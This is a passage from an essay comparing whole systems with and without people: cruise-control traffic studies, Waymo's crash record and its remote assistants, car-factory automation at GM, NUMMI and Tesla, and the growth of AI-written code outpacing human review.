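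Hindsight affects inquiries too. In June 2016 a Boeing employee asked what would happen if MCAS received a faulty reading, and an engineer replied that it would shut down immediately. Another wrote that a pilot who kept fighting MCAS might end up with the aircraft badly out of balance, but doubted that this was a safety issue. These messages look damning now, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure received an estimated 600,000 pages of records, and a search that large would probably find worried messages about a safe aircraft as well. Kroll and colleagues argue that organisations usually know about hazards before a disaster and fail to act. Judging how negligent that is requires knowing how many similar warnings were not followed by a disaster.

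Inquiries are much better at testing guarantees than at showing whether automation makes an activity safer overall. One flight can disprove the assumption that a trained crew will always recognise a failure at once, and one branch's accounts can disprove the claim that a shortfall shown by the computer must be real. Judging overall safety also requires counting the journeys, payments and accounts that went well, as researchers have begun to do for robotaxis.

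## Whole systems compared with and without people

Counting the journeys that went well is one example of assessing a whole system. A firm that replaces a person with a machine needs to know how the whole system performs afterwards, and the machine's score on the person's old task doesn't measure that.

Suppose one worker cuts 10 parts an hour and another, who could handle 12, assembles them. The owner buys a machine that cuts 20 an hour. The workshop now finishes only 12 products an hour, and eight cut parts pile up each hour. If the pile gets in the assembler's way and slows them to nine products an hour, the workshop makes less than the 10 it made before.

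Researchers have compared whole systems in traffic, robotaxis, car factories and software. Hardly any of these systems runs without people, so the comparisons are mostly about where people are and what they still decide.

### Cars in a line

On a busy road, a jam can form without an accident, a junction or roadworks. One driver brakes slightly, the next brakes a little harder, and the disturbance travels backwards until somebody has to stop. Small differences in how each car responds can determine whether the disturbance grows or fades. A 1 km/h dip in speed becomes nearly 10 km/h after 24 cars if each car amplifies it by 10%, but shrinks to under 0.1 km/h if each car reduces it by 10%.

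In *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured this in a line of 25 cars that people drove along a straight highway in Hefei, China. They then kept the lead car's recorded movements and replaced the 24 followers with simulated cars on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a set gap from the car ahead. Other researchers had fitted the simulation's settings to a commercial system.

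In the run examined most closely, the human drivers absorbed small changes in the leader's speed, while the simulated cars turned the same changes into six waves of stop-and-go traffic. The two lines of cars had similar average speeds in all four scenarios but very different estimated fuel use.

| Scenario | People (litres per 100 km) | Simulated cruise control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 6.1 | 28.5 | 4.7 |
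| Mild disturbance | 6.3 | 31.1 | 5.0 |
| Strong disturbance | 7.4 | 32.0 | 4.3 |
| Repeated stop-and-go | 8.2 | 22.1 | 2.7 |

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the time gap, the number of seconds a car travels behind the one in front. Commercial cruise control keeps this nearly constant. Ignoring a small fixed distance, a car with a 1.5-second gap follows at 15 metres when travelling at 10 metres per second, and at 22.5 metres when travelling at 15. People vary the gap, and above roughly 24 km/h the more cautious gaps lengthen with speed. If a driver's gap grows from 1.5 to 2 seconds over the same change in speed, the distance doubles to 30 metres. When the car in front slows, the driver can use some of the extra distance and so brakes less.

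This variability depends on the situation, as the law of requisite variety requires. The turning point ranged from about 14 to 34 km/h across drivers, but all 11 drivers in a separate test had one. The 22 commercial systems in a European database showed no such pattern.

The main weakness is that the automated line was only simulated. It also accelerated and braked more violently than real traffic would. In the "stable" scenario, its typical acceleration or braking was 6.2 metres per second squared, nearly as hard as an emergency stop, compared with 0.3 for the human drivers. Anyone in such a car would soon switch the system off. The fuel ratios therefore probably exaggerate the problem, although road tests by other researchers have also found that commercial cruise control tends to amplify disturbances.

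People did not always drive smoothly either. In the strong-disturbance run, they spent 15% of the time almost at a standstill. Zhou and colleagues also did not give the simulated cars a human pattern of spacing to see whether the waves disappeared, so the proposed mechanism is plausible but untested.

An older experiment shows how much depends on the rule a car follows. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) put 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre circular track. With people controlling every car's speed, stop-and-go waves formed within three minutes in all three runs. The researchers then changed how one car drove, and compared the best stretch of each run with the stretch when waves first appeared.

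| Control of the one car | Fuel use of all cars | Variation in speed | Traffic flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer, at a speed an observer chose | −42.5% | −80.8% | +14.1% |
| Trained driver, at a speed an observer chose | −22.1% | −49.5% | +9.8% |
| Computer, at a speed it calculated | −28.1% | −54.7% | −2.5% |

The controlled car held close to the average speed of the traffic, letting a gap open when the car in front sped up and closing it when that car slowed. The wave came back when the observer raised the target speed from 7.5 to 8 metres per second, slightly faster than the traffic could go.

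So one automated car smoothed the flow of about 20 human-driven cars by driving more steadily than they did. A person could do much the same by following a simple instruction to drive at 14 or 16 miles per hour unless safety required a lower speed. The problem in the simulated line therefore seems to be the fixed time gap rather than automation itself. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, later found that a single automated car could also smooth dense traffic on a four-lane stretch of motorway near Nashville.

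The two experiments' findings about human drivers also conflict less than they appear to. Stern and colleagues told their drivers to concentrate on catching up whenever a gap opened, so that nobody would smooth the traffic on purpose. That instruction discouraged the generous spacing that Zhou and colleagues credit with absorbing disturbances.

### Robotaxis and their crash record

Smooth traffic is not necessarily safe. The best evidence on safety comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. Its record provides a crash rate for machines, which was missing from the 94% figure for driver error.

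The latest peer-reviewed comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, a team led by Waymo's own researchers. It covers 56.7 million miles. The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the same cities, excluding freeways. The team adjusted it in two ways:

- They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile.
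- They raised the human rate of injury crashes to allow for the 32% or so that nobody reports to the police.

Waymo had fewer crashes, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's *Safety Impact* page now covers 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, using the same method.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
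|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row represents about three crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. Deaths alone are still too rare to compare. Americans drive roughly 90 million miles for each road death, so average drivers would have caused only about three deaths over this distance.

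Waymo has an interest in these results, but other kinds of evidence support them. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than human drivers. The reductions were nearly as large compared with people driving the newest cars, which have more safety equipment.

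The 68% reduction reported earlier comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read robotaxi companies' reports of 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one. This excluded scrapes that the companies must report but ordinary drivers ignore. That left 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles.

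Its cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into its cars 40% less often than they ran into each other, though that difference could be due to chance. This is some evidence against the worry that robotaxis cause crashes by braking unexpectedly while avoiding the blame.

The size of Waymo's advantage depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Most of the gap presumably comes from Waymo's two adjustments and from the area covered, since Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area. Waymo did better than human drivers on either benchmark, but a reader who sees only one percentage may not realise how much judgement went into it.

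Teoh and colleagues add several other cautions:

- The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't mean matching a sober, attentive one.
- The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco.
- The results apply to Waymo alone. Cruise, a rival whose car dragged a pedestrian in 2023, published too little about its mileage for anyone to calculate a similar rate. Uber's fatal crash in Tempe involved a test car with much less mature software.
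- Robotaxis could add traffic to the roads, which would offset some or all of the benefit.

The last point matters for the whole system because robotaxis travel many miles empty. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes the institute studied had nobody inside. If half of all their miles were also empty, a crash rate 68% lower per mile driven would be only 36% lower per mile driven with a passenger. That could still be a large improvement, and taxis with drivers also travel empty between fares.

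### The people behind the driverless car

In an earlier paper, *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues described a service with no human driver "either in the vehicle or remotely". That is accurate, but people can still help the cars remotely. Waymo explained in a 2024 blog post that a car in an ambiguous situation, such as an unusual arrangement of traffic cones, can send a question to a remote assistant. The assistant looks through the car's cameras and answers the question or suggests a path. The car keeps control of the steering and brakes and can reject the suggestion.

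In February 2026 Waymo told the US senator Edward Markey that about 70 human assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one person for about every 40 cars. Waymo confines human judgement to exceptions, which works as long as only a few arise at once.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put traffic lights out across much of the city. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requested confirmation from a human assistant. Waymo said afterwards that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited in the road for a reply while traffic built up around them. Waymo suspended the service until the following day.

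Such a system can fail abruptly. Suppose ten assistants each answer one question a minute, or 600 an hour in total. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 asks a question every two hours, the assistants receive 500 an hour and can keep up. If a power cut then makes 200 of those cars ask every five minutes, the total rises to 2,800 an hour. The queue grows by 2,200 questions an hour, even though the assistants are working as quickly and carefully as before.

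A thousand human drivers would each have decided for themselves what to do at those junctions. Some would have decided badly, but none would have had to wait for a decision from an office. Removing the drivers made individual crashes rarer but gave the whole fleet a shared weakness. Crash rates count only collisions, so they leave out the jam and the lost journeys.

Waymo's remedy was for its cars to ask people for confirmation less often. It said it had introduced the requests out of caution when the service was new, and that it would give the cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This may well work for power cuts, but the next event that confuses every car at once will probably be something else, so the company also needs either spare assistants or cars that can get out of the way without help.

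Waymo's crash record includes the effects of its remote assistants, good or bad. Teoh and colleagues note that the federal data do not distinguish between steering a car remotely and only advising it, and they want regulators to record the difference. Without that information, nobody outside the company can estimate how safe the cars would be with no people at all. The record is still strong evidence that a system with far fewer people can be safer, at least in the cities where Waymo has operated.

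### Robots and teamwork in car factories

Car makers had already tried to remove people from their factories. In the 1980s General Motors (GM), then the world's largest car maker, spent tens of billions of dollars on new plants and equipment, partly to catch up with Japanese rivals. Its showpiece was the Detroit-Hamtramck plant, which opened in 1985 with about 260 robots. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the next year that the plant was making 30 to 35 cars an hour, but GM had designed it for 60. *The Economist* later described robots that smashed cars, sprayed paint everywhere and fitted the wrong parts.

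GM was also running a very different experiment in California. In 1982 it had closed its Fremont plant, where a fifth of the workers might be absent on a given day. Two years later it reopened the plant as NUMMI, a joint venture with Toyota. Toyota managed it, rehired many of the workers and used fairly ordinary equipment. *The Machine That Changed the World* (Womack, Jones and Roos, 1990) compared NUMMI with a conventional GM plant at Framingham, Massachusetts, and with Toyota's plant at Takaoka in Japan, adjusting labour hours for differences between the cars.

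| | GM Framingham | NUMMI | Toyota Takaoka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly hours per car | 31 | 19 | 16 |
| Assembly defects per 100 cars | 135 | 45 | 45 |
| Typical stock of parts | 2 weeks | 2 days | 2 hours |

NUMMI needed 39% less labour than GM's Framingham plant and produced a third as many defects. Framingham was not one of GM's highly automated plants, so this comparison shows the effect of management and organisation rather than robots.

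The better evidence on automation comes from a survey of car assembly plants around the world. The most automated plant, in Europe, had automated 48% of its assembly steps but needed 70% more labour per car than the most efficient plant, which had automated only 34%. Badly organised high-tech plants tended to hire about as many technicians and support staff as the assembly workers they removed. Automation still accounted for roughly a third of the difference in productivity between plants, so machines usually saved labour, but they saved much less where the rest of the factory worked badly.

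NUMMI's managers tried hard to reduce human variability, so the plant's success is not evidence that variability helps. In a 1993 article for *Harvard Business Review*, the management researcher Paul Adler described how workers timed each other with stopwatches, agreed on the best way to do each task, and wrote it down for everyone on every shift to follow. This resembled Taylor's method, except that the people doing the job set the standard and could propose a better one. Any of them could also pull a cord to call for help and, if necessary, stop the line.

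This arrangement removed much of the variation in how people did the same task but kept their judgement about what the task should be. It suggests that work can be standardised without marginalising the worker, although Taylor had treated the two as a single choice.

NUMMI closed in 2010 and the electric-car maker Tesla bought the building, where it tried to automate much of the Model 3's final assembly, which other manufacturers still left mostly to people. Tesla planned to make 5,000 cars a week by the end of 2017, but made only 793 in the last seven working days of that year. In April 2018 its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that excessive automation had been his mistake and that "humans are underrated".

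Tesla removed a complicated network of conveyor belts and put people back into parts of battery production and general assembly. One machine was supposed to pick up fluffy fibreglass mats and place them on top of battery packs, which robots did badly and human hands did easily. Engineers then tested cars with and without the mats, found no difference in noise, and dropped the part. Tesla had spent months automating an unnecessary step, and measuring how fast the robot placed the mats would not have revealed that.

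Tesla reached its target of 5,000 cars in the last week of June 2018, but by then it had also built an extra assembly line in a large tent, so nobody can say how much of the increase came from replacing robots with people. Tesla told shareholders that it had cut back automation only temporarily and still hoped to automate those steps fully. The episode is good evidence that a firm can automate too early, but we can't learn much from it about which tasks will always need people.

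### More code, but not much more software

Software teams are now going through a similar change, and they keep unusually complete records of it. A developer normally submits new code as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the program. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief had told them to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by completed pull requests.

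They got there in ten months. The average active developer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, when AI was writing about 90% of them. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply divided their work into smaller pieces. Part of the increase came from changes that affected everyone at the company, and a more cautious estimate is that using AI raised a developer's output by 46%.

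The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow their own AI-written changes with a bug fix. On these measures the company got twice as much work at the same quality. But it had also changed how it checked the work. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, because both the number of active developers and their productivity rose, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Applying the company's review rates to those volumes gives a rough estimate of how the checking changed.

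| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as much code as before, but the amount that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. Most of the additional human reviews were approvals without comments. Automated reviewers went from covering about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

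The data are consistent with the optimistic reading that much of the old human review was unnecessary and the company lost little by dropping it, but He and colleagues warn that they cannot rule out harm to quality. Reversals are a crude sign of problems, because developers reverse a change only if somebody notices a problem soon enough. Code that works today but is hard to understand may cause no reversals for years. Less review could also mean that fewer people notice problems, which would keep the number of reversals low.

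Reviewers did check AI's work, though. Among changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those written with AI received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion.

Other projects show the same pressure on reviewers. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted pull requests in open-source projects close without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human review in open-source AI projects becomes less common as signs of automation increase. Giving reviewers AI doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of the developers it surveyed used AI to understand or guide their reviews, but found no sign that AI review removed their difficulties with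 volume.

A pull request is still only a step towards something a customer can use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and measured their output at several stages. They compared developers who had adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. For those who used every kind of tool, including agents that work alone, the gains shrank at each stage:

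- 180% more commits, which are saved sets of changes
- 50% more projects worked on
- 30% more releases, which are finished versions that others can install

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a weak-link model, in which each stage combines what the previous stage produced with human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that neither could replace the other at all, and higher values mean that one can more easily make up for a shortage of the other. If X is the code arriving at a stage and H is the human effort there, and both count equally, then:

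output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

An elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. With both inputs starting at 1, the formula gives the following results.

| Code arriving | Human effort | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.00 |

Doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%. However much code is added, output can't rise by more than 26% unless people do more at the next stage or a machine takes over their part. The earlier example of a one-hour review in a ten-hour process had the same kind of limit.

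The pattern fits this model, but it does not prove that slow human reviewers are the cause. Developers may have used AI for experiments they never intended to release, or the extra code may not have been worth releasing. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, and their data do not cover software that companies build for their own use.

They also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps had risen overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release had not increased in any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest number of users. Either many of the additional apps were poor, or people had no more time and attention to give them. Faster reviewing would not help with either problem.

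### What to do with the human steps that remain

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, each improvement in the machines makes the remaining human task more valuable, and this applies to a person whose work limits the output of a whole system. A firm can respond by hiring more people for that task, giving them better tools, or removing the task. Cheek would remove it wherever a machine could decide equally well. The right choice depends on what the task contributes besides delay, which a firm can't learn by tracking only the number of pull requests.

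NUMMI's managers could see what a stopped line cost, but they kept the cord because a defect was cheaper to fix at its source than at the end of the line. A software company could make the same calculation by experiment. It could send a random sample of AI-written changes to reviewers with enough time to read them properly, put the rest through automated review only, and count the faults, security holes and hours of repair from each group over the following year. If the results were similar, the company could safely stop paying for human review. If they differed, it would know roughly how much a good reviewer is worth, and could hire more before buying more tools to write code.
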